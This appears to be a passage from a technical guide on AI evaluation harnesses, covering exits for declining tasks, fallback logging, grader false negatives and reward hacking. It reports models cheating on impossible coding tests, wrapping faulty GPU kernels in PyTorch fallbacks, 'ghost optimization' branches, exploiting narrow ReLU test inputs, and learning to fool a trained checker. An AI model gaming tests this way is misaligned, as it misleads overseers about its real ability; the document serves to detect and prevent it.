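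The guidance combines an explicit way to decline with a ban on fitting the code to the test, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A ban alone can greatly reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, changing only the prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, although o3 still cheated on 33% with the strictest wording. The extra attempts also used the same 20 contradictory tasks, so they do not show whether the guidance would make models report conflicts even when the tests are sound.

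Kimi K3 usually explained the conflict and submitted the cheating solution anyway, so a model can report a conflict without declining the task. Flagging the conflict should end the run, as it did in *ImpossibleBench*, or the harness should give no credit when a flagged run passes.

The zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not hold for every set of tasks. On *ImpossibleBench*'s own LiveCodeBench problems, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the company's own impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. Because these rates depend so much on the tasks and the wording, developers have to test an exit in their own harness to know whether it works.

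### Checking whether a declined task was too hard

A system that declines a task may have been unable to do it or may have given up early, and its stated reason is weak evidence of which. In one example from Arora and colleagues, a model asked for the side length of a hexagon set up some similar triangles, wrote "this is getting quite complex" and answered that it did not know. This remark does not show whether another attempt would have found the answer.

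A better check is to rerun a sample of the declined tasks without the option to decline. If the system succeeds in more than a share *c* of these runs, it should not have declined for that value of *c*. Each task needs several runs, because a system that solves a task half the time still fails four times in a row about 6% of the time.

The evaluator should also look at the success rate on each task. Suppose that 50 declined tasks get four runs each and that 30 of the 200 runs succeed. The average success rate of 0.15 is well below a price of 0.4, so the system seems to have been right to decline. But if all 30 successes come from eight of the tasks, the system can solve those eight almost every time and declined them needlessly.

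The AIME results allow a rough version of this check, because the same model was instructed always to attempt an answer in the *c* = 0 setting. Switching from the most cautious setting to this one eliminated declines on 73.3% of runs but added successes on only 3.1%. The net success rate on the extra attempts was about 4%, far below the 80% needed to make an attempt worthwhile. The model was therefore mostly right to decline, although these totals don't show which problems it should have attempted.

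Removing the option to decline can also produce false successes. GPT-5 cheated six times as often on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks when it could not submit a flag. A pass in the re-run is evidence of ability only if the grader would catch such cheating, and on a task with contradictory tests, a pass shows that the system cheated. A failure is also inconclusive, because a system that avoided the task the first time may not try seriously the second time.

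An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by including tasks known to be solvable or impossible. Declining a task the system has reliably solved before is a mistake, and so is submitting a passing solution to an impossible one. If the system declines a task as faulty, the evaluator can require it to identify the fault and then check that claim, which is usually easier than establishing what the system could have done. Tasks that are merely ambiguous need separate treatment.

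### The exit as a new target

Rewarding a system for declining gives it another way to earn points without doing the work. In the maze, the network learned to collect that reward every time. Even without training, a system that declines everything scores 0.4 when *c* is 0.4, more than one that attempts every task and solves 35% of them. This result is intended, because the scoring rule gives a decline much more credit than an error. It is still strange for a benchmark of ability, so the evaluator should publish each system's rates of success, error and declining next to its combined score.

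Kalai and colleagues' scale has a practical advantage: a system can't get a positive score by doing nothing, so nobody can present such a score as evidence of ability. A system that always declines scores 0, while the one that solves 35% of the tasks and gets the rest wrong scores about −0.08. Both scales rank the two systems in the same order. The null-agent test also still works, because a score above zero indicates a fault. On the other scale, a harness that treats an empty response as a decline would give the null agent 0.4 on every task. The evaluator can prevent this by giving credit only for an explicit decline and scoring an empty response as an error.

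Penalties for wrong answers require a change to the fail-closed rule. If a wrong answer scores −0.67 and a crashed grader scores 0, a system that would otherwise answer wrongly can gain 0.67 points by crashing the grader. A default branch must therefore assign the lowest score on the scale, which is no longer zero.

The reward for declining, *c*, can also be quite low if its only purpose is to keep systems from wasting effort on impossible tasks. If the grader reliably rejects cheating, declining is the only way to score on such a task, so even *c* = 0.05 makes it the best choice. A system that follows the break-even rule would still attempt everything it has more than a 5% chance of solving. It is less certain that a system would learn to do this in training. In the maze, the network stopped declining at *c* = 0.1, but every maze was solvable and its initial success rate was already about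 twice *c*, so that result is weak evidence about a mixture of possible and impossible tasks.

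## Recording and auditing how often fallbacks are used

An evaluator who gives no credit when the grader crashes, or 0.05 when a system declines a task, is predicting how the system will respond, but can't confirm that prediction from the average score. If the average rises from 40% to 45%, the system may be solving more tasks, or more of its answers may be reaching a loose parser that favours them. The evaluator can tell which happened only if the harness recorded the path each run took.

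### What to record

Every default branch, fallback and exit needs a fixed name, and the harness should write a record each time a run reaches one. When MMLU-Pro's script falls back on the last capital letter in a text, for example, the record might look like this:

```python
record_branch(
    branch="parser.last_capital_letter",    # one fixed name per branch
    run="r-0412", task="law-077", attempt=2,
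    model="checkpoint-1800", harness="2.3.1",
    trigger="no match for 'answer is' or 'Answer:'",
)
```

The recorded trigger should be specific, because a developer can do little with "parser failed". The record needs both the model version and the harness version, since fixing the parser changes the fallback rate even if the model stays the same. Whether the run earns credit is usually not determined until scoring, after the fallback branch has run, so the harness has to add the result to the record then.

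If no run reached a fallback branch, the report should still list it with a count of zero. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the branch was unused or its author forgot the logging call. Developers who inject faults to test a grader before release can use the same faults to test the logging, since each one should leave a record. The harness must keep these records where the system under test cannot write, or the system could delete them.

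### All runs and credited runs

An evaluator can divide the number of fallback uses by the number of runs, or the number of credited fallback uses by the number of credited runs. When a system starts to exploit a fallback, the second rate usually reveals the change sooner.

Suppose a system reaches a loose parser in 20 of 1,000 runs and earns credit on two of those 20. It also earns credit on 98 runs that never reach the parser, so the parser is used in 2% of all runs and 2% of credited runs. At the next checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), the system reaches the parser in 25 of 1,000 runs and earns credit on 12 of them, and it still earns credit on 98 runs that don't reach it. The rate over all runs rises to 2.5%, which could easily be due to chance. The rate over credited runs rises to 10.9%, or 12 of 110. At the earlier rate of 2%, only about two of those 110 runs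 would have used the parser.

More generally, suppose a branch always earns credit, a share *r* of runs use it, and the other runs succeed with probability *p*. The branch then accounts for *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*) of the credited runs, which is close to *r*/*p* when *r* is small. If *p* is 10%, a branch that only 1% of runs use accounts for 9% of the credit. This warning sign is clearest on hard tasks, where training also favours the branch most.

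In a fail-closed grader, no default branch should earn credit, so even one credited use means there is a bug. The rate of default use across all runs is still worth tracking, because each use is a grader failure that someone has to repair.

### Fallbacks inside the submitted code

A harness can log its own branches, but the system may also submit work that contains a fallback. Several well-documented cases involve generated GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor in many parallel threads. In each of KernelBench's 250 problems, the system gets a reference implementation in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and must write a faster version. The grader compares the outputs of the two versions on random inputs and then times both. A system that cannot write a working kernel can still get the right output by calling PyTorch.

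*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes reinforcement learning on 180 of these problems. In early experiments, smaller models often submitted code that copied the reference, inherited from it, or wrapped a faulty kernel in an exception handler that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. The paper gives no rate for these submissions.

The scoring rule makes the fallback attractive. A correct submission earns 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the reference. A submission that falls back on PyTorch runs at about the reference's speed, so it earns about 1.3 points, whereas a genuine kernel that takes twice as long as the reference earns only 0.8.

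The training method makes this worse. It samples 16 answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer scores by using a fallback and the other 15 score zero, the fallback answer gets a training signal of about 3.9, however small its score, because the division cancels the score's size. If eight answers had the same positive score and the rest scored zero, each of the eight would get a signal of only 1. A fallback is therefore reinforced most when every other answer in its group scores zero. Baronio and colleagues blame this normalisation and switched to a larger model that could solve more of the problems honestly.

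### Searching the code or observing what runs

They also gave zero reward to any submission that contained "try", "except" or "pass", or that called PyTorch's ready-made operations. Such a ban is easy to implement and reliably blocks the exact patterns it lists. But it also rejects a legitimate kernel whose exception handler only frees memory before reporting the error. If the check is a plain substring search, it also rejects the word "entry" and any comment about a second "pass" over the data.

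The ban on PyTorch operations also needs exceptions. Baronio and colleagues write in one place that they reject code containing `torch.nn`, PyTorch's library of neural network building blocks. But the kernel they present as a success stores its weights in `torch.nn.Parameter`, which their prompt explicitly allows, so the rule they applied was presumably narrower than that description.

A submission can also fall back without an exception handler. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) identifies six kinds of reward hack. In one, called "ghost optimization", the submission contains an optimised branch that never runs because a condition always selects the ordinary PyTorch operation. In the paper's example, the code uses PyTorch if a certain extension is missing, and the extension is always missing.

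Tehrani and colleagues check submissions without running them. Their program starts at the submission's entry point, follows every name mentioned there, and gives zero reward if it never reaches a kernel. This catches a submission that defines its only kernel and never mentions it again. A ghost optimisation still passes because it mentions the kernel in a branch that never runs, so they ask GPT-5 to look for reward hacks in the code that passes.

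The most direct method is to observe which kernels run. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) modified the software that launches kernels written in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming, so that it records each launch. They run each submission in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, and mark it incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either. They use both modes because some submissions checked which mode they were in and skipped the computation in the default one.

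The table shows how the three rules, as their authors describe them, would treat six kinds of submission. The entries are inferred from those descriptions and have not been tested. The table omits Tehrani and colleagues' GPT-5 judge.

| Submission | Text ban | Following names | Recording launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty kernel with a handler that calls PyTorch | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects if the kernel never starts |
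| Optimised branch that never runs | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| PyTorch does the work and a kernel copies the result | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Kernel that returns its input unchanged when the input has the size used in the test | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Genuine kernel with a harmless exception handler | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Genuine kernel for most steps, with PyTorch for one | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

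Baronio and colleagues reject the last kind because their models replaced easy steps and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. But mixing custom code with PyTorch can be good engineering. Liu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's library has highly optimised convolutions, and one of their better submissions leaves its convolution to PyTorch.

Requiring a recorded Triton kernel launch can also reject correct submissions. KernelBench contains three problems whose reference outputs zeros for every input. A submission that returned an array of zeros without launching a kernel would be correct and very fast, but the rule would mark it as wrong. It is better to remove such problems, as *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did.

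Liu and colleagues report that, as their 14-billion-parameter model trained, the rate at which their check found hacks on KernelBench's second level fell from about 20% to about 3%. On the first level, the trained model's rate was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training reward had only required the code to contain the marker that declares a Triton kernel. The two models also differ in other ways. Because Liu and colleagues used the same check to train their model and to measure the result, the low rate shows that the model learned to pass this check, but the model may still use hacks that the check cannot detect.

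A recorded launch doesn't show that the kernel did anything useful. In one submission, the kernel ran but took only 0.014% of the GPU time, because it replaced a trivial sum and left everything else to PyTorch. In a better submission, the generated kernels took 86.15%. Unlike a yes-or-no record, this share measures how much a single run used the fallback. Liu and colleagues added it to the reward for correct submissions. They also used it to filter the training data, discarding every submission below 30% and keeping every one above 40%.

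### Reporting a legitimate fallback

Falling back on PyTorch is cheating only if the system reports the result as a generated kernel's. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speeds up existing PyTorch models by replacing some of their operations with generated kernels. The system falls back on PyTorch when a generated kernel is missing, gives wrong results on the recorded examples or runs more slowly than the original. For each operation, it records whether it chose a generated kernel, a wrapper around existing library code or a PyTorch fallback. Wrappers count towards the speed of the finished package but not towards the number of wins for generated code.

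*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to report the use of a fallback. In SEVerA, a language model writes agent programs that must satisfy a formal rule on every input. For example, an agent that adds proofs to a program must leave the program unchanged. Each time an agent calls its language model, the model gets up to five attempts, and a checker tests each output against the rule. If all five fail, the agent uses a simple fallback that provably satisfies the rule. Since the fallback could account for much of the score, the paper reports how often it produced the final output, how well it does alone, and how much of SEVerA's gain over the best competing system remains without the fallback cases.

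| Benchmark | Final outputs from the fallback | Score of the fallback alone | Gain over the best baseline | Gain without fallback cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 21.3 points | 21.3 points |
| HumanEvalDafny (program proofs) | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.1 points | 8.1 points |
| DafnyBench (program proofs) | 7.9% | 29.3% | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
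| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 15.6% | 5.2% | 11.4 points | 10.6 points |
| τ²-bench, airline (customer service) | 21.6% | 5.4% | 13.2 points | 9.7 points |

Running the fallback alone also works as a null-agent test. On DafnyBench, SEVerA's fallback returns the program unchanged and still scores 29.3%, because some programs need no further proof. This result matters to anyone who uses DafnyBench.

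Most of SEVerA's gain remains when the fallback cases are removed. The gain shrinks most on the airline tasks, by 3.5 points, or about a quarter. The airline test set has at most 40 tasks, so the 21.6% fallback rate represents only about eight of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 36%.

The table could also include the share of SEVerA's successes that came from the fallback. Readers cannot work out this share from the fallback's score on all tasks, because the agent falls back only after five failed attempts, and the tasks where this happens are probably harder than average. For the same reason, anyone who removes the fallback cases from one system's score should remove the same tasks from its competitor's.

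### When a change deserves a review

If a fallback branch is normally used in 2% of runs, a batch of 1,000 runs should use it about 20 times. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4. A count of 41 is 4.7 standard deviations above the average and would occur by chance in about one in 50,000 batches, so it warrants a review.

A lower threshold would detect smaller changes but raise more false alarms. A count of 34 or more, about three standard deviations above the average, occurs by chance about once in 400 batches. An evaluator who monitors ten branches at 50 checkpoints makes 500 comparisons and should expect roughly one such alarm even if nothing has changed.

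These figures treat the 2% baseline as known. If the evaluator estimated it from 20 uses in an earlier batch of 1,000 runs, both counts are uncertain, and the rise from 20 to 41 is only about 2.7 standard deviations. The rise is still worth investigating, but the baseline should come from a larger sample if possible.

The runs may not be independent either. Suppose the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each task triggers the branch either every time or never. At a rate of 2%, the standard deviation is then 14 uses, so a count around 40 is not unusual. The evaluator should therefore also count how many different tasks reached the branch. The record should also mark verdicts that the grader reused, because a single faulty verdict can appear many times in the count. Tehrani and colleagues' grader, for example, reuses an earlier result if a new submission differs only in comments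 or formatting, and over three weeks about 16% of its lookups found a stored result.

A count of zero is weak evidence that fallbacks are rare unless the number of runs is large. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no uses in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate after *n* runs without a use is 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

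There are often too few credited runs for a statistical alarm on fallback use to be reliable. With 50 credited runs and a usual fallback rate of 2%, three or more runs would use a fallback by chance about 8% of the time. It is simpler to read the transcript of every credited run that used a fallback, which in this example means reading one or a few.

### Harder tasks and later checkpoints

A rising fallback rate may mean only that the tasks have become harder. LARK uses language models to help prove that GPU kernels are correct. One step is to prove that a kernel has no races, which occur when two threads use the same memory in an uncontrolled order. Ordinary software generates this proof if it can, and a language-model agent serves as the fallback. According to *LARK* (2026), the fallback never ran in 40 verifications of benchmark kernels, but it ran for five of ten production kernels because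 the software could not determine which memory they use. The agent proved four of the five free of races and reported a specific race in the other, so the fallback worked as intended.

At those rates, a test suite of 40 benchmark kernels and ten production kernels would have a fallback rate of 10%. If the developer changed the mix to ten benchmark kernels and 40 production kernels, the rate would rise to 40% even though the system had not changed.

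The evaluator should therefore compare checkpoints on the same tasks, with the same harness version and number of attempts, and report the rate separately for each level of difficulty. If the rate rises only on newly added tasks, the likely explanation is difficulty. A rise on old tasks suggests that the model is the cause, especially if the rate over credited runs rises too. Running a stricter grader on the same submissions, as Hu and colleagues did, can help distinguish the two explanations, because harder tasks alone cannot explain why the pass rate rises under the permissive grader but stays flat under the strict one.

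A fall in the fallback rate can also have more than one cause. Banerjee and colleagues compared two versions of SEVerA on HumanEvalDafny. In one, the model just tried again after a rejected attempt, and in the other it also received feedback on which part of the rule it had broken. This feedback reduced the fallback rate from 9.1% to 5.1% and raised the success rate from 88.8% to 97.0%. Since the successes must pass a formal verifier, the model was probably doing better work. If the fallback rate falls but independently checked success doesn't rise, the system may have moved to a branch that nobody is counting.

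Useful warning signs can be simple. The model that Baronio and colleagues trained always began its reasoning with "Okay," at first, but later produced openings such as "Okay Amigos". They tracked the share of answers without the usual opening, which started to rise around training step 48, about 15 steps before repetitive nonsense appeared. They noticed the sign only after training had gone wrong, so it might not work for another model, but the count takes almost no effort to keep.

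### Reading the transcripts

A count can show which runs to examine, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why the fallback ran. The reviewer should read all the credited runs that used a fallback and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because a system may have found a route that the log does not name.

Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read, so evaluators often use language models to read them, and these models also make mistakes. Shao and colleagues' model missed 9 of 38 cases (24%), but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between 13% and 39%. Fetanat's code judge did far worse on a different task, so an evaluator needs to measure the model's error rate on labelled transcripts from the evaluation being audited.

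Giving the model the recorded result, as CAISI does, helps when the grader is right. But when the review is meant to find false passes, seeing a recorded pass may lead the model to believe the work was sound. One solution is to have the model judge the transcript first without the result and then with it, and have a person review the runs where the two judgements differ.

Even a fairly accurate reader can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the reader catches 76% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, it flags 76 cheating runs and 99 honest ones. Voiding every flagged run could therefore remove valid scores, so a flag should start a review, and the score should change only after a person or an independent check confirms the cheating. *LARK* describes a similar safeguard. A language-model analyst can stop a verification it considers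 hopeless, but the system does not act on that verdict if a second analyst disputes it.

The evaluator can still use unconfirmed flags to estimate how common cheating is. In this example, the reader flags 1.75% of runs. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 76% detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (0.0175 − 0.01)/(0.76 − 0.01), or 1%, which is the true rate. The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately both rates were measured, and when cheating is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change it a lot.

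The reader also misses 24 cheating runs, which are now among the 9,825 unflagged runs. A person who read a random 300 of the unflagged runs would find no cheating about half the time.

### Cheating that no branch records

Some false passes leave no unusual record because the run takes the normal path through the grader. The forged test results in SWE-bench Verified are one example. Another comes from KernelBench, whose original harness ran the submitted kernel immediately after the reference. The kernel's output could occupy memory that still held the reference's correct answers, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. It would launch normally, call no fallback and trigger no exception. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the submitted kernel first.

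Zhang and colleagues found a submission by GPT-5.5 that exploited the test inputs. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but the original test used only random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The submission returned the input untouched whenever it had the size used in the test, for a measured speedup of 374 times. The grader would have logged an ordinary pass, but a record of kernel launches would have exposed the exploit.

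Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative numbers expose the ReLU shortcut without anyone monitoring which branch ran. The hidden tests affected 11.6% of problems across the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to exploitation of the narrow test inputs, but the tests can also catch unintentional numerical errors, such as overflow on large values. They did not vary the dimensions of the inputs, because writing a kernel for specific dimensions is a legitimate way to make it faster. A kernel that gives wrong results for all other dimensions would therefore still pass.

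## Correct work that strict grading rejects

When a strict grader cannot read an answer or crashes on it, the run scores zero even if the work was correct. Whether these false failures are acceptable depends on how they compare with the false passes that strictness prevents.

### The effect of both errors on a score

Let *a* be the system's true success rate, *b* the share of its correct runs that the grader rejects (the false-negative rate) and *f* the share of its wrong runs that the grader passes (the false-pass rate). The grader then reports

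observed score = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

The first term counts correct runs that pass, and the second counts wrong runs that pass. The table applies the formula to a system that solves 30% of its tasks.

| Grader | *b* | *f* | Observed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | 1% | 5% | 33.2% |
| Strict | 8% | 0.2% | 27.7% |
| Permissive, after the system has learned to use an open branch | 1% | 60% | 71.7% |

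Before any optimisation, the two graders are similarly accurate, with the strict one 2.3 points too low and the permissive one 3.2 points too high. In the last row, the system solves no more tasks than before, but its score has more than doubled.

Optimisation can raise *f* because the system decides what to submit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic reward checkers, describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker.

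Training does not raise *b* in the same way. The false-negative rate depends mostly on the grader, although it can rise if the system starts solving harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

False negatives also cap the score. A perfect system scores only 1 − *b*, or 92% with the strict grader in the table, and a developer could easily mistake the missing 8% for tasks that are still too hard for the system.

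If two systems have the same *b* and *f*, the grader ranks them correctly when the two error rates add up to less than 1. If *b* differs, the ranking may be wrong. Suppose *f* is zero and one system solves 60% of the tasks, but the grader rejects 15% of its correct runs, perhaps because the system formats its answers unusually. It scores 51%. A system that solves 55% and has only 5% of its correct runs rejected scores 52.3% and ranks higher. False passes can also distort a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard wrong.

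An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the score in the same way as a count of cheating flags, with *a* = (score − *f*)/(1 − *b* − *f*). However, most audits measure the share of *rejected* runs that were correct, whereas *b* is the share of *correct* runs that were rejected. Suppose the audited share is 10% and there are no false passes. If the system passes 80% of its runs, the grader has rejected correct work in 2% of all runs, and *b* is 2/82, or 2.4%. If the system passes only 20%, *b* is 8/28, or 29%.

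### Tests that ask for more than the task does

In coding benchmarks, many false negatives come from the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

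In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name. A working fix that gives the function another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what was described. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

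If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But 83.6% is not a firm limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one problem, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and identified the software version that had introduced the parameter. A model that has memorized the original code can therefore have a lower *b* than an equally capable model that hasn't, and this difference can reverse their ranking.

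OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision then found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review.

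Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so they can accept an incomplete fix rather than reject correct work. This was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these tasks leaves 23.3% and 24.7% of the benchmark with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit of the whole set, similarly reports that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

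Some of these tasks must be possible to pass. If all of them rejected every correct solution, no model could score above about 77%, but OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3%. The models that passed them may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them from training.

### Web and desktop agents

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs in which agents operated websites or desktop software and which five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

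| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failure | Grader rejected correct work | Broken task | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The graders rejected correct work in 10.7% of these runs, and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, which no agent could have completed. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the string comparison rejected its answer. OSWorld's graders check the final state of the machine, and they rejected valid solutions that left it in a state the author had not foreseen.

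The samples are too small to rank individual benchmarks by reliability. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the reviewers' estimates of the share of failure verdicts that were wrong also varied, from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one group of people. Dong and colleagues did not examine any passing runs, so their audit does not estimate *f*. WebArena's string matching is also known to pass incorrect work, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstates agents' performance by 5.2%.

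### Checking mathematical answers

A mathematics grader has to recognise equivalent answers, such as when the answer key gives an interval and the model writes the same solution as an inequality. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The abstract describes 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it applies only to the rejected ones. Since the model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, *b* was probably closer to 10%.

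In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. One checker also missed more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve.

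A language model can be a less accurate checker than a set of rules. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. A system that solves 30% of the problems would score 26.9% with the rule-based checker and 48.7% with the language model.

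*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) looked for the causes of these rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In the default configuration of the math-verify library, 93.0% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation. Fixing only those would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. These percentages do not predict how often a checker would reject a real model's answers, because models do not produce all of these variations equally often.

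False negatives slow training. Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem, so if all of them score zero, the model learns nothing from that problem. In the early training steps that Xu and colleagues examined, Prime Verifier found no correct answer among eight attempts on about 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for the language-model judges. These false negatives affected up to 20% of the model's answers, and the model did not quickly learn to avoid them, possibly because it is not shown which notation the answer key uses.

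Random false negatives do somewhat less damage than random false passes. In a coding experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, the researchers added enough random errors to weaken the reward signal to 30% of its normal strength. The model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. Both kinds of error lowered the score even though the model could not learn to trigger either.

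### Strict defaults and bad tests

Some of these losses come from strict defaults, which give a correct output zero when the grader cannot process it or does not recognise its form. Others come from a faulty test or task. Any grader that relies on the same test will reject the same work, whatever its default branches do.

| Finding | Output not processed or recognised | Faulty test or task |
| --- | --- | --- |
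| SWE-bench Verified, 82 of 138 audited problems | None reported | All |
| SWE-bench Pro, about 23 to 25% of tasks | None reported | All |
| Computer-use agents, 23 of 150 failures | 16 | 7 |
| Prime Verifier, 38.5% of rejected answers | Nearly all | A few wrong answer keys |
| Xin's SymPy-based checker, 12.7% of rewritten answers | All | None |

The SWE-bench figures are therefore evidence that coding tests need better review, but they are almost no help in estimating how much correct work fail-closed scoring rejects. The missing `get_annotation` function is a borderline case, because the tests stop with an import error. A fail-open grader that gave credit for errors would pass the correct fix, but it would also pass every wrong fix that lacked the function.

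The 16 computer-use runs are also open to interpretation. The graders completed their checks, but they checked only for particular answers or final states and scored everything else as failure. A longer list of accepted outcomes would have passed these runs, whereas crediting every unrecognised outcome would also have passed the genuine failures.

The last row is the clearest example of strict defaults rejecting correct work. Xin's checker based on SymPy, an algebra package, judged every rewritten answer correctly when it reached a verdict. Its entire loss came from answers it could not process, like the eleven problems that Fetanat's older scorer set to zero by design. The other checkers returned a verdict on every answer, but Xin's method cannot always separate wrong verdicts from processing failures, because a checker may catch its own parsing error and return "false".

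Prime Verifier's 38.5% excludes correct answers that were rejected for being outside the required box, because Xu and colleagues considered only boxed answers. Zhu and colleagues, like UK AISI, would count those excluded answers as genuine failures if the task had stated the format.

### A second grader for rejected runs

One remedy is to keep the strict grader and send only its rejections to a second one. TinyV, a small language model, rechecks answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It is given the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and classifies the rejection as correct or mistaken. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training with TinyV raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, and increased computing time by about 6%.

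For the first model, almost all of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from hard-to-check answers. Its results on the other three benchmarks changed by about one point or less. The training problems were also ones where Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects (2026)* also found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

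A second grader gives every rejected wrong run another chance to pass, and these usually far outnumber the rejected correct runs. Suppose the strict grader in the first table scores 1,000 runs. It rejects 24 correct runs and about 699 wrong ones. If the second grader passes 60% of those correct runs and 3% of the wrong ones, it adds 14 deserved passes and 21 undeserved ones. The result is much better with a checker like Prime Verifier, where the same second grader would add about 23 deserved passes and two undeserved ones for every 100 rejected answers.

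The 3% can grow under optimisation. Huang and colleagues used a small general-purpose language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised the average score after training from 55.0% to 57.3% and added 25.7% to the training time. They found no reward hacking in that run. They then trained the same small model specifically to check answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the system being trained learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted, and the best average score was only 55.6%. A checker's accuracy on answers collected beforehand therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be when a system is rewarded for producing answers it accepts.

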